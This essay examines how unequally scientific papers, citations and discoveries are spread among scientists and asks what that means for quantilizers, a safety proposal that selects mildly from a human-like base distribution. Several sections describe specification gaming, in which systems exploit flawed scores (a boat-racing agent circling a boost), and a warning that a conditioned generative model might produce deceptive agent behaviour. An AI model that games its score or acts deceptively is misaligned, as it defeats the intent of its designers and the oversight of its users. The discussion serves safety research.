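# The heavy-tailed distribution of scientific output and what a human-like prior contains

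## Heavy tails, human-like base distributions and limited selection

A small minority of scientists and inventors produces a large share of the world's papers, citations and major discoveries, while most people who publish at all publish little. Researchers have measured this concentration for about a century, mostly as evidence about talent, luck and the organisation of science. It also matters for AI safety, because some proposals for safe AI systems start from a model of what humans would do and select only mildly among the actions it generates. Whether such a system could do outstanding science depends on whether the model includes outstanding scientists and how often it produces work like theirs.

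### Normal, lognormal and power-law distributions

Adult height roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most values are close to the mean and large deviations are very rare. Normal distributions arise when many small independent influences add up. When the influences multiply instead, the result is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The difference matters a lot for skilled work. Suppose writing a good paper takes ten separate abilities, and one scientist is 20% better than her colleague at each of them. She is 20% more productive if the abilities add, but about six times as productive (1.2 to the tenth power) if they multiply.

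In a power law, the share of cases of size n is proportional to n raised to a fixed negative power, so doubling the size divides the share by the same number at any starting size. Lognormal and power-law distributions can both be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a normal curve and a few cases account for much of the total.

The table below shows how the three distributions differ for an invented population of scientists with a median of 10 papers each. The normal distribution has a standard deviation of 3 papers, and the lognormal has a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm of the number of papers. In the power law, the share of scientists with n papers is proportional to n⁻³.

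| Distribution | Top 10% starts at | Top 1% starts at | Top one in a million starts at | Papers written by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14 | 17 | 24 | 2% |
| Lognormal | 36 | 102 | 1,160 | 9% |
| Power law | 22 | 71 | 7,070 | 10% |

The most productive scientist in a million writes little more than twice as much as the median scientist under the normal curve, but more than a hundred times as much under either heavy-tailed distribution. The lognormal gives a higher output than the power law at the top 1%, but at one in a million the power law's figure is six times as large. Data on ordinary and good scientists can therefore look much the same under both heavy-tailed distributions, which differ clearly only at the extreme, where there are very few scientists to count.

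"One in a million" refers to a quantile, the value that 999,999 of every million cases do not exceed. The phrase means little until someone names the population, since one in a million is 8,000 people out of eight billion but only ten in a profession of ten million.

### Why some proposals limit selection

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target for control. In AI, the regularity is usually the link between a score designers can write down and the result they want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several cases. A system trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to raise its score by circling endlessly through a single boost, and never completed the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew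 long legs and fell over.

Hard selection is the problem because it can exploit errors that ordinary testing misses. Suppose a score overstates the true value of actions by one unit on average, across everything a person might plausibly do. All of that error could come from a single action that people take once in a billion times, whose value the score would then overstate by a billion units. Someone who tests the score on ordinary behaviour will find it reliable, but a system that searches for the highest-scoring action will choose the one for which the score is worthless.

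In a research agenda on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, Taylor and colleagues (2016) explain why it is not sufficient to tell a system to stop at "good enough", a rule that economists call satisficing. If a clever system is asked to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as is physically possible, which would meet the requirement. A threshold on the score rules out plans that achieve too little, but not plans that achieve the goal in an extreme way. Taylor and colleagues observe that many AI systems have optimized mildly only because they lacked the capability to do otherwise, and that this protection steadily disappears as systems improve.

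### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limit in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer as taking a probability distribution over actions (the base distribution), sorting the actions by expected utility and selecting at random from the top fraction. In MIRI's example, the base distribution weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

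Carey's formal definition uses D(a), the probability of action a under the base distribution, and q, the fraction to keep. Actions that score above the cut-off get probability D(a)/q, actions below it get zero, and an action exactly on the cut-off gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the system approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action that the base distribution can produce.

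The safety argument follows from the division by q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Now suppose that each action carries a hidden cost, never negative, which the score omits. The expected cost is the sum over actions of probability times cost, and since no probability has grown by more than 1/q, neither has the sum:

expected hidden cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution.

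If a person doing the task would cause a disaster once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause it at most once in 100,000 attempts, which many users might accept. With q = 0.000001, the bound rises to one disaster per attempt. The guarantee still holds, but it no longer rules anything out, because a system that caused the disaster every time would satisfy it.

These are worst cases. If hidden costs were independent of the score, selection would not change the expected cost, which reaches the bound only when all of the cost lies among the top-scoring actions. Goodhart's law is a reason to fear something close to that. Taylor's optimality result also concerns the worst case. If designers know only the average hidden cost under the base distribution, no rule with the same worst-case cost achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

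The factor 1/q also caps the benefits, and the actual gain depends on the shape of the distribution. If the score is the number of papers in the table above, the average score of the top one in a million is about 2.5 times the overall average under the normal curve, 87 times under the lognormal and 1,000 times under the power law. Selecting this deeply is hardly worthwhile unless the tail is heavy, because the bound allows hidden cost to grow up to a million-fold in all three cases.

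### What the guarantee needs

A bound that multiplies the base distribution's hidden loss is useful only if that loss is small. Carey uses k for the largest expected hidden loss that the human demonstrations may contain, and the guarantee is then the expected score of the selected actions minus k/q. His reasoning is that a teacher may forget to mention something in the instructions, provided that the teacher's own conduct gets it right. At q = 0.1, a hidden loss of one dollar per action becomes at most ten dollars. At q = 0.000001, it becomes at most a million dollars. To keep the limit at ten dollars at that q, the demonstrators would have to lose no more than a thousandth of a cent per action, and few human activities have so little hidden loss.

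The selection rule alone does not provide this safety. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considers a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, in which every available outcome is equally likely. This quantilizer satisfies the 1/q bound, but its base distribution reflects no human caution, so the bound limits its departure from a distribution that nobody had reason to trust.

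The guarantee also requires the hidden quantity to measure only harm, not a mixture of harm and benefit. Carey proves that if actions can be both much better and much worse than their score, without limit in either direction, a quantilizer has no guarantee and only plain imitation keeps one. This is because large harms and large benefits can cancel in the average, and selection can then keep the harms while discarding the benefits. The result is a problem for scientific work, where much of a discovery's value lies in consequences that no score at the time would have included.

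Repetition weakens the bound further. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system picks each of six successive steps from the top tenth, a particular sequence can become a million times as likely as it was for a human, and a research project has many more than six steps. Selecting once among whole plans restores the factor 1/q but requires a base distribution over complete projects.

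Experimental evidence is limited. Carey tested quantilizers on three small control tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game), each with a deliberately misleading score. He trained them to imitate only the higher-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, they did better by the true measure than systems trained to maximize the misleading score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, even though the theory offered a guarantee for pinball, and only for pinball. The pinball data consisted of 380 games, so the best 1% was about four games. Selecting the top one in a million by filtering demonstrations would require at least a million of them.

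### Rare people in a model of human behaviour

Nobody can write down the probability of everything a human might do, so the base distribution has to come from data. A base distribution meant to match what humans would do or write is called a human-like prior, and a language model trained to predict human text is the closest existing approximation. An engineer could use such a model to build an approximate quantilizer by sampling many outputs, scoring them and choosing at random among the best tenth. The entry *Quantilization* on the forum LessWrong, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. It is useful here because it limits how much expected harm can increase as selection favors rarer outputs.

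For Taylor and colleagues, the main difficulty is finding a measure over actions such that a random action from its top 1% would probably solve the task and a random action from the whole measure would be safe. These demands are compatible for tasks that a competent professional can do on a good day, but they conflict for tasks that almost nobody has ever managed. Great discoveries are extraordinary and unconventional nearly by definition, and MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that agents of this kind seem less likely to find extraordinary and unconventional strategies, which reduces both the benefits and the risks of advanced AI.

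Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, makes the sceptical case by arguing that it is a mistake to picture Newton or Einstein as a scaled-up version of a top-10% student. He thinks breakthroughs come from asking new questions and challenging what one has learned, as Copernicus did with the knowledge of his day. His evidence is anecdotal and does not show how common such people are. Einstein did fail his first entrance examination for the ETH in Zurich, for example, but he was sixteen. The claim is still worth testing, because if Wolf is right, selecting more strictly among the outputs of good students would only yield the work of very good students.

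A model of human writing, however, can learn from more than good students. The work of Newton and Einstein, and a large literature about it, are also available as training text. Whether a quantilizer can produce new work of that quality depends on the probability that the model gives to such work. If the probability is zero, no value of q will help, since a quantilizer never takes an action that its base distribution excludes. If it is one in a million, q must be about 0.000001 before such work makes up most of what the system selects, and hidden cost can then rise as much as a million-fold. The probability also depends on how rarely people do such work, not only on how rare those people are. If a one-in-a-million scientist has her important idea on one working day in a thousand, that day's work is one in a billion among everyone's working days.

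An engineer could try to reduce the amount of selection needed by conditioning, which means restricting the model's outputs to those that fit a given context, such as a prompt describing an outstanding scientist. Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), warns that this changes what the guarantee covers. Actions taken by very capable agents are riskier as a class than ordinary human actions, and a model prompted for them is more likely to produce a deceptive agent's behaviour by accident. He concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model and has a large downside, and that a bigger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive. His objection is strong whenever the required q is tiny, but much weaker if exceptional work is only moderately rare in the base distribution, which depends first on how unequally output is spread among the scientists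 whose writing the model learns from.

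## How concentrated scientific and inventive output is

How unequal scientists' output is depends on what one counts. Paper counts measure activity, and citation counts measure how much attention the work gets from other researchers. Neither measures discoveries, meaning results that change what people know or can do. Databases list papers and citations, but nobody keeps a neutral list of discoveries, so researchers rely on a historian's selection or a proxy such as very highly cited papers.

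### Lotka's inverse-square law

The American statistician Alfred Lotka made the classic measurement in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926). He counted the entries under each name in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, for the 6,891 authors whose surnames began with A or B. He did the same for 1,325 physicists in Felix Auerbach's book of historical tables, which covered physics up to 1900 and listed only outstanding contributions.

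In both sources, about a quarter as many people had two entries as had one, and about a ninth as many had three. Lotka's law generalises this pattern:

share of authors with n papers = C / nᵃ

Here a is the exponent and C is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. With a = 2, C is 6/π², or about 0.61, so 61% of authors should have a single paper. The actual figures were 58% for the chemists and 59% for the physicists. Lotka fitted exponents of 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists. He used only the first 30 points for chemistry and the first 17 for physics because the numbers beyond them were too small and erratic.

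Suppose the exponent is exactly 2 and nobody writes more than 1,000 papers. About 61% of authors then write one paper each and together produce 13% of the total. Only 0.55% of authors write 100 or more papers, but they produce 31% of the total. If the maximum is 10,000 papers instead, the proportion of authors with 100 or more barely changes (0.60%), but their share of all papers rises to 47%. The share that the law predicts for the most productive authors therefore depends heavily on the maximum, and Lotka excluded the most productive authors when he fitted the law.

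Output among Lotka's chemists was less concentrated at the extreme than the inverse-square law predicts. The law would give about 42 authors with 100 or more papers, but there were only four (0.06%), who wrote 3% of the total. Lotka remarked in a footnote that there were somewhat more very productive people than the law implies, but his table for chemistry has fewer at every threshold from 13 papers upwards. Output was still very unequal. Totals calculated from his table show that the most productive 1% of chemists wrote about 16% of the papers and the top 10% wrote about 53%.

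### Price's square-root law

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made the stronger claim that half of all papers in a field come from the square root of the number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, ten would write half the papers, and in a field of 10,000, only a hundred would.

Price's law follows approximately from the inverse-square law if the tail extends as far as the size of the population allows. In the example with a maximum of 1,000 papers, half of the papers come from the 2.5% of authors who wrote at least 24 each. A population of about 1,600 is just large enough to expect one author beyond 1,000 papers, and its square root, 40, is also 2.5% of the population. Real tails end sooner, so it takes more people to write half the papers. The square root of the number of chemists in Lotka's data is 83, but the top 83 wrote only 18% of the papers, and it took about 600 to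 write half.

The law also cannot hold both for separate fields and for those fields combined, as the blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out. If two separate fields each have 100 authors and the same total output, and ten authors write half the papers in each, then 20 of the 200 authors write half of the combined total, but the law requires 14.

Recent checks in single fields have not supported Price's law either. In *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies*, the law concerns the top 121 of 14,660 authors, but even the top 309 contributed to only 24% of the papers. *Knowledge Mapping of Enterprise Network Research in China* reports that the top 20 of 968 researchers wrote or co-wrote 21% of the papers. Including the next 11, to reach the 31 that the law requires, could raise the share to 26% at most. In *Dispersion and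 Disparity*, a review of research on climate communication, 16 core authors had written under 6% of the papers. Narrow topics are a harsh test because many people who appear in them once publish mostly elsewhere. But *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"*, which derives the exact distribution that would satisfy the law, also found no evidence that this distribution describes real publication counts. Output is concentrated, but Price's law greatly overstates the degree.

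### Shockley's product of abilities

Neither law explains why output is so unequal. The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, offered an explanation in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far larger gap than in simpler acts such as running a mile.

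His explanation was that a paper has to clear a series of hurdles. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists all eight:

- thinking of a good problem
- working on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- deciding when to stop and write up
- writing adequately
- profiting from criticism
- submitting the paper to a journal
- persisting with the changes that the journal wants

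If a scientist clears these hurdles with probabilities p₁ to p₈, her rate of publication is proportional to their product, p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. A scientist who is 50% better than average at each hurdle publishes about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as an average one. She doesn't need exceptional ability at any of them, but a near-zero probability of clearing even one would reduce her output to almost nothing. Few people are good at all eight. If the abilities were independent, only one person in 256 would be above the median on all of them.

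Shockley inferred from the shape of the distribution that output is a product of several factors. The shape is weak evidence for these particular factors, because any multiplicative process gives a similar shape, including one in which early success brings the resources for later success.

The physicist Clarence Zener made the idea precise in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968). He assumed that each factor is equally likely to take any value from zero up to a fixed maximum, so with n factors nobody can exceed 2ⁿ times the average. He tested this on Shockley's data from the Los Alamos laboratory, where 161 men published 258 papers in four years and more than a third published nothing. A model with three factors fitted the data well. Its maximum was eight times the average, or 13 papers, and the most productive men came close to that.

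### Power law or lognormal

A product of many independent factors approaches a lognormal distribution, whereas Lotka's law is a power law. Researchers can rarely tell from data which is right, because the two differ clearly only at the extreme. On a log-log plot of frequency against output, a power law is a straight line, and a lognormal bends so gradually that it can look straight across the range where most authors fall. Researchers also do not always compare the two. The web page *Leaky Pipelines* notes that some data published as following a power law fit a lognormal better.

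Two re-analyses of Lotka's chemists suggest that neither simple distribution fits the most productive authors. Zener (1970), in *Statistical Theories of Success*, found that both matched the data only for low and moderate output, and that the most productive chemists wrote less than a lognormal implies. His own model fitted the whole range once he raised the number of factors to eight. He attributed three of these to the person, four to the working environment and one to the match between the author's interests and the coverage of *Chemical Abstracts*. These attributions are speculative, since he chose the number of factors to fit the data and named them afterwards.

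*Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law* (Smolinsky, 2015) compares a pure power law with one multiplied by an exponential term, which makes the frequency of high outputs fall faster. The version with the cutoff fitted significantly better, although Smolinsky cautioned that in samples this large even small differences produce impressive test statistics. The table below shows how many of the 6,891 chemists should exceed each level of output, based on his fitted values.

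| Papers in ten years | Actual chemists | Pure power law | Power law with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 484 | 482 | 448 |
| 30 or more | 78 | 161 | 89 |
| 100 or more | 4 | 50 | 5 |
| 346 or more | 1 | 15 | 0.01 |

The pure power law is almost exactly right at ten papers but predicts twelve times too many people at a hundred. For a one-in-a-million chemist, which is far beyond the data, it implies about 980,000 papers in ten years, or an absurd 270 a day. The version with a cutoff implies about 370 papers in ten years, and Zener's eight-factor model implies about 290.

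The last row of the table is the main difficulty for the cutoff, which makes a chemist with 346 papers very unlikely. The one chemist in that row, Abderhalden, averaged a paper every eleven days. Lotka thought such cases perhaps belonged in a separate category, because the papers were not the work of one person without help.

The evidence for a thinner tail concerns the number of papers. Writing papers takes time, which limits how many one person can produce. Citations and practical value have no such limit, because a paper that took a month to write can influence thousands of others. A cutoff in publication counts therefore does not imply a cutoff in the importance of the work.

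### Papers in modern databases

Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, found 15,153,100 author identifiers for 1996–2011 in Scopus, a large index of scientific literature. Only 150,608 of them, just under 1%, had published something in each of the sixteen years, but this group appeared on 41.7% of all papers.

The comparison exaggerates differences in ability. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2000 or retired in 2008 could not have qualified, however productive, and many of the 15 million were presumably students who published once and left research. The group also consists of the most persistent authors, who are not necessarily the most prolific. Still, the figures give another reason to reject Price's law. Times Higher Education's *The 1 per cent at the centre of research* puts the total at 25 million papers.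 Under Price's law, half of these would come from about 3,900 authors, the square root of the total number of authors. Each would have needed to produce roughly 3,200 papers, or 200 a year.

National data avoid some of these problems. In *Top performers and top journals*, Kwiek and Roszka (2026) studied 144,314 Polish scientists and their 433,546 articles from 1992 to 2021, in 15 fields of science and technology. They compared the most productive tenth in each discipline with everyone else in each of five periods. They also cite their earlier finding that the top 10% of Polish scientists wrote about half of the country's output and the top 1% about a tenth, with little change over three decades. The average scientist in the top tenth thus wrote about nine times as much as the average scientist outside it. Kwiek had earlier found that the top tenth also wrote about half of the output across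 11 European countries.

These shares are close to those of Lotka's chemists a century ago, whose top tenth wrote 53%, even though the profession has since changed so much in size and organisation. The new Polish study also found that top performers differed from their colleagues almost entirely in how much they published in the most prestigious journals, not in the middle or lower ones. This counts against the idea that the most productive scientists simply write more minor papers, though prestige is not the same as quality.

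### Citations

Citations are more concentrated than papers. In the study of 15 million authors, Ioannidis and colleagues found that the continuous publishers appeared on 41.7% of all papers but 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations. A paper with at least one continuous publisher was therefore about nine times as likely to pass 1,000 citations as a paper with none. Part of the gap may come from team size, since a paper with thirty authors is more likely to include a continuous publisher and may also attract more citations. We also can't tell from these figures whether the group's individual papers are better, which is a question about hit rates.

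Inequality in citations has also grown. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) followed 4 million authors and 26 million papers. The most-cited 1% of scientists increased their share of citations from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, rose from 0.65 to 0.70. A lognormal distribution with a Gini coefficient of 0.70 would give the top 1% about 20% of citations, close to the actual 21%. A lognormal is therefore a reasonable approximation up to the top 1%, but this comparison doesn't test whether it fits the top one in a million.

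Some of this inequality reflects differences in citation habits between fields, since a typical paper in cell biology collects more citations than one in mathematics. *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality* (Crespo, Li and Ruiz–Castillo, 2013) examined 4.4 million articles in 22 fields and attributed only 14% of the inequality among articles to differences between fields. *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti, 2016) found high inequality within institutions and journals too, with Gini coefficients of around 0.66 and 0.58 respectively. These coefficients describe papers, not people, so even a model that reproduced only one institution's publications would include very unequal work.

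### How much co-authorship inflates the figures

Most of these counts give every author full credit for every paper, so the head of a large laboratory whose name goes on every paper the group produces can seem to do the work of twenty people. Few people could do most of the work on more than 72 papers in a year, but Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack, in *The scientists who publish a paper every five days*, found more than 9,000 people who had put their names to that many in a single calendar year between 2000 and 2016.

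Dividing credit among coauthors can greatly reduce measured concentration. Suppose each paper by a continuous publisher had five authors, only one of whom belonged to that group. If the authors shared credit equally, the group's 41.7% of papers would amount to about 8% of all credit, which is still about eight times its share of authors but much less extreme. The true figure is higher to the extent that continuous publishers write with each other or in smaller teams.

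In the cases researchers have tested, output remains skewed when credit for a paper is divided among its authors. In Shockley's data from Brookhaven National Laboratory, each author of a two-author paper received credit for half a paper, and the counts still fitted Zener's three-factor model, with its ceiling of eight times the average. Undivided counts from Los Alamos fitted the same model, so dividing credit seems to have made little difference in laboratories of the 1950s, when teams were smaller than they are now. For the modern period, Nielsen and Andersen found that the top 1%'s share of citations rose both when each author received full credit and when each paper's citations were divided by its number of authors. Larger teams therefore do not explain all of the growth.

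Dividing credit equally among coauthors is also crude, because a technician gets as much as the person who had the idea. It can understate an exceptional scientist's contribution as easily as full counting can overstate it. Lotka's method had a different bias because he credited each joint paper only to its senior author.

### Inventors and patents

Patents provide a separate record of inventive work, much of it by people in industry who publish few papers. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* reports that Shockley found that patents per person follow a lognormal distribution, as papers per person do. Francis Narin and Anthony Breitzman reached a similar conclusion in *Inventive Productivity* (1995), a study of semiconductor inventors, a few of whom held a large share of the patents.

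The value of patents is also very uneven. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000), Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The most valuable 10% brought in 48% to 93% of the total returns, depending on the data set. Industrial researchers have a similar rule of thumb that of every hundred patent applications, about ten lead to something commercially significant and one changes an industry.

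Inequality among inventors and inequality among inventions would compound each other if prolific inventors also made the most valuable inventions, and would partly cancel out if prolific inventors filed many trivial patents. Financial returns measure inventive achievement imperfectly, because they also depend on marketing, timing and legal protection.

### Discoveries

Auerbach's tables, which list important contributions to physics, are the closest thing in these data to a count of discoveries. Adding up Lotka's figures gives the top 1% of the 1,325 physicists about 12% of the listed contributions, and the top 10% about 44%. Two physicists had 48 entries each, while 784 had only one. These contributions were slightly less concentrated than ordinary papers in chemistry, where the corresponding shares were 16% and 53%.

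The comparison is misleading, however, because Auerbach's tables include only physicists who made an outstanding contribution, whereas a chemist needed only one publication of any kind to appear in the index. If only one physicist in ten made a listed contribution, the top 10% of those listed would be the top 1% of all physicists, and that 1% would have made 44% of the discoveries. A count of entries also gives a new theory of motion the same weight as an improved instrument, so it understates how much of the progress in physics came from a few people.

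## Do leading scientists publish more, or succeed more often per paper?

A scientist can produce more landmark work than her colleagues by writing more papers or by having a higher hit rate, which is the share of her papers that reach a stated high level of impact. The Scopus figures for continuous publishers do not distinguish between these explanations. If the leaders only write more papers, a system that imitates ordinary scientists can catch up by writing more too. But if the leaders have a higher hit rate, the system has to reproduce something ordinary scientists lack.

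### The equal-odds rule

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton is the best-known advocate of the volume account. He arrived at his equal-odds rule, as *Not Quite Equal Odds* recounts, after two decades of research on outstanding achievements, both across people and within careers. Under this rule, a creator's number of hits is on average proportional to total output. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write it as

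H = ρT + u

where H is a scientist's number of hits, T is her total number of works, ρ is the average hit rate and u is her own departure from the average. If ρ is 0.05, a scientist with 20 papers should have about one hit and a scientist with 200 should have about ten.

The reasoning behind the rule resembles Shockley's, applied to ideas instead of people. *Scientific Creativity* rates an idea by multiplying its scores on three criteria, so most ideas have no creative value and a few have a great deal. Anyone who wants more creative ideas therefore has to risk more uncreative ones.

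The rule requires only that hit rates be unrelated to output, so they can still differ between people. A perfectionist with five hits in ten papers and a mass producer with two hits in 200 can both fit, as long as other scientists balance them. *Strict Equal Odds*, by Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues, provides a separate test of the stricter claim that everyone has the same hit rate. The test compares the actual spread in hits with what chance would produce. If everyone had a hit rate of 5%, scientists with 100 papers would average five hits, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A wider spread would mean that some people succeed more often per paper.

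The number of works a person produces seems to be only weakly related to their average citations per work. Among 1.5 million inventors with US patents, the correlation between the number of patents and the average citations per patent was 0.04. The corresponding correlation for papers was practically zero among 1,742 psychologists in German-speaking countries and 0.07 among 20,296 scientists with long careers in many fields. Output explained at most 0.5% of the variation in average citations in these groups. But the last group mixes fields with different citation habits, which could hide a stronger relationship within each field.

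The stricter claim fits the data poorly. Forthmann and Dumas re-analysed the records of 50 eminent American neurosurgeons, and a model that gave each surgeon a personal rate of citations per paper fitted far better than one with a common rate. Six surgeons had clearly higher rates than nearly all the others. Elsberg was one of the most prolific and had appeared in an earlier list of the ten most creative, but his rate was near the bottom of the 50. The equal-odds rule can therefore be roughly right about prolific scientists as a group even when individual hit rates vary a lot.

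### The random-impact rule

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate the effects of output, luck and the individual scientist. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least twenty years. They measured a paper's impact by the citations it received from those journals in its first ten years.

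Most physicists published their most-cited paper in the first twenty years of their careers, when they also published the most papers. To test whether output explained the timing, the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers and left the publication dates unchanged. The shuffled careers peaked at the same time as the real ones, so the early peak reflects higher output rather than greater ability.

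A scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale forced him to retire. The rule also held in six other disciplines, both for people who worked alone and for those in teams.

The volume account works well within one career, because each additional paper has the same chance as the others of being the best. But the rule concerns only the order of one person's papers, so it would hold equally well if some scientists drew all their papers from a much better distribution than others.

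### A model without personal differences

Sinatra and colleagues next built a model in which all scientists draw their papers' impact from the same distribution and differ only in how many papers they write. This model reproduces the random timing of the best paper, but it fails in two other respects.

In the model, every scientist's papers draw their citations from the same distribution. A prolific scientist has more chances of a big success, as in reality, but the citations of the best paper do not rise with output at the rate found in the data. The model also implies that the average citations of a physicist's other papers would be little help in predicting those of her best one, but in the data, physicists with very highly cited best papers tend to have well-cited other papers too.

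### Impact as a product of person and luck

The repair was to give each scientist a constant personal factor, the Q parameter:

impact of a paper = Q × p

Here p is the potential of the project, which each scientist draws at random from the same distribution. A scientist with a Q of 5 gets five times as many citations from the same draw as one with a Q of 1. Q, p and the number of papers N are all lognormal in the model, and the table gives the fitted values in natural logarithms.

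| Quantity | Mean of the logarithm | Variance of the logarithm | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (potential of a paper) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| Q (personal factor) | 0.93 | 0.21 | 2.5 |
| N (papers in a career) | 3.34 | 0.33 | 28 |

A paper's impact is the product of p and Q, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. Since p is unrelated to Q, the variances of those logarithms also add, giving 0.93 + 0.21 = 1.14 for a single paper's log impact. Luck (p) accounts for 0.93/1.14, or about 82%, of this variance, and the person (Q) for about 18%. "Luck" here means everything that varies between papers by the same scientist, including the choice of problem.

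Q and N have a covariance of 0.09, equivalent to a correlation of 0.34, which Sinatra and colleagues describe as a slight association. A physicist with twice as many papers as another would typically have a Q about 20% higher. Prolific physicists therefore also write somewhat better-cited papers, so the equal-odds rule does not hold exactly for the physicists in this study.

### Why 18% matters so much at the extreme

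A share of 18% can explain why certain people produce most of the landmark work, because the personal factor multiplies every paper a scientist writes, and a modest shift of a whole distribution has a large effect on its tail. The table below uses the fitted values to compare a physicist of median Q with one whose Q is one standard deviation higher, which makes all her papers 1.6 times as highly cited.

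| Citations in ten years | Share of papers above this level, median Q | Share with Q one standard deviation higher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 3.0 |
| 200 | 0.017% | 0.097% | 5.5 |

Whether leading scientists stand out more for how much they publish or for how often their papers succeed depends on how many citations count as success. An increase of one standard deviation in output multiplies both the number of papers and the expected number of hits by 1.8, whatever the citation threshold. For papers with ten citations, volume and hit rate are about equally important. For papers with 200, which only 5% of the physicists ever wrote, a higher Q matters about three times as much as a higher output.

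The gap is wider still for outstanding individuals. About one in 700 of these physicists would have a Q of 10 or more, at least four times the median. Each paper by a physicist with a Q of exactly 10 is about 90 times as likely to pass 200 citations as one by a physicist with the median Q. Publishing more also helps scientists with a high Q much more than those with a low Q. Sinatra and colleagues compare careers of 100 papers. With a Q of 1.2, the best paper should get about 30 citations, and writing another 100 papers would raise that by only seven. With a Q of 10, the best paper should get about 250, and another 100 papers would raise that by more than 50.

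These tail figures depend on p being lognormal well beyond the range that contains most of the data. They are also based on citations, and Mikhail Simkin has objected that Q may measure an author's reputation.

### How much of the variation is personal

The physicists in the main sample had all lasted twenty years in one discipline, so they probably differ less than scientists in general. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the Q model to 1.2 million scientists in 14 fields and found that differences between people mattered much more. Luck accounted for between 52% of the variance (in theoretical computer science) and 56% (in space science and astronomy). That leaves 44% to 48% for the person, more than twice the share among the physicists. Some of the increase may be spurious, because an estimate of Q from a handful of papers still reflects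 a good deal of luck.

These estimates give very different values of Q for exceptional scientists. With the physicists' variances, a one-in-a-million scientist has a Q about nine times the median. If differences between scientists accounted for 45% of the same total variance, that scientist's Q would be about 30 times the median. The 82:18 split is best read as a result about established physicists, with 18% a low estimate of the person's share for scientists as a whole.

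### Hot streaks

The model also assumes that Q stays constant. Sinatra and colleagues checked this by comparing the two halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers each, and for 95% of them the difference was within what chance would produce. But the test would usually miss a real change of 30% or 40%, because with 25 papers in each half, luck alone could make the two estimates of Q differ by up to about 70%.

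In *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Lu Liu and colleagues (2018) found that a person's best works tend to cluster. Most of the people they studied had a limited period of clearly better work than usual, and generally only one. The streak could begin at any point in their sequence of works, and they did not produce more during it. This is compatible with the random-impact rule, because a streak that starts at random puts the best paper at a random position, but the second-best paper is likely to be close to it.

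Hot streaks are evidence against the view that volume alone explains success, because a scientist's hit rate rises during them without any rise in output. They also weaken the idea of Q as a fixed trait, because a career average understates what a scientist can do in her best few years and overstates what she does in the rest.

### Quantity and quality in Sweden and Italy

Data on whole countries include many ordinary scientists, whom the long-career samples leave out. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015), in *Does Quantity Make a Difference?*, examined the 2008–2011 publications of 48,000 researchers in Sweden. The most productive 6.3%, with more than eleven papers each, accounted for 37% of all papers and 53% of those in the most-cited 1%. Their papers were about 1.9 times as likely as other researchers' to reach the top 1%.

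The study also reports how many outstandingly cited papers (roughly the top 2–3%) researchers had at each level of output. Dividing these counts by the number of papers gives the hit rates below.

| Papers in four years | Hits per 100 papers, medical and life sciences | Hits per 100 papers, natural sciences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 9–16 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 17–32 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
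| More than 32 | 6.8 | 5.6 |

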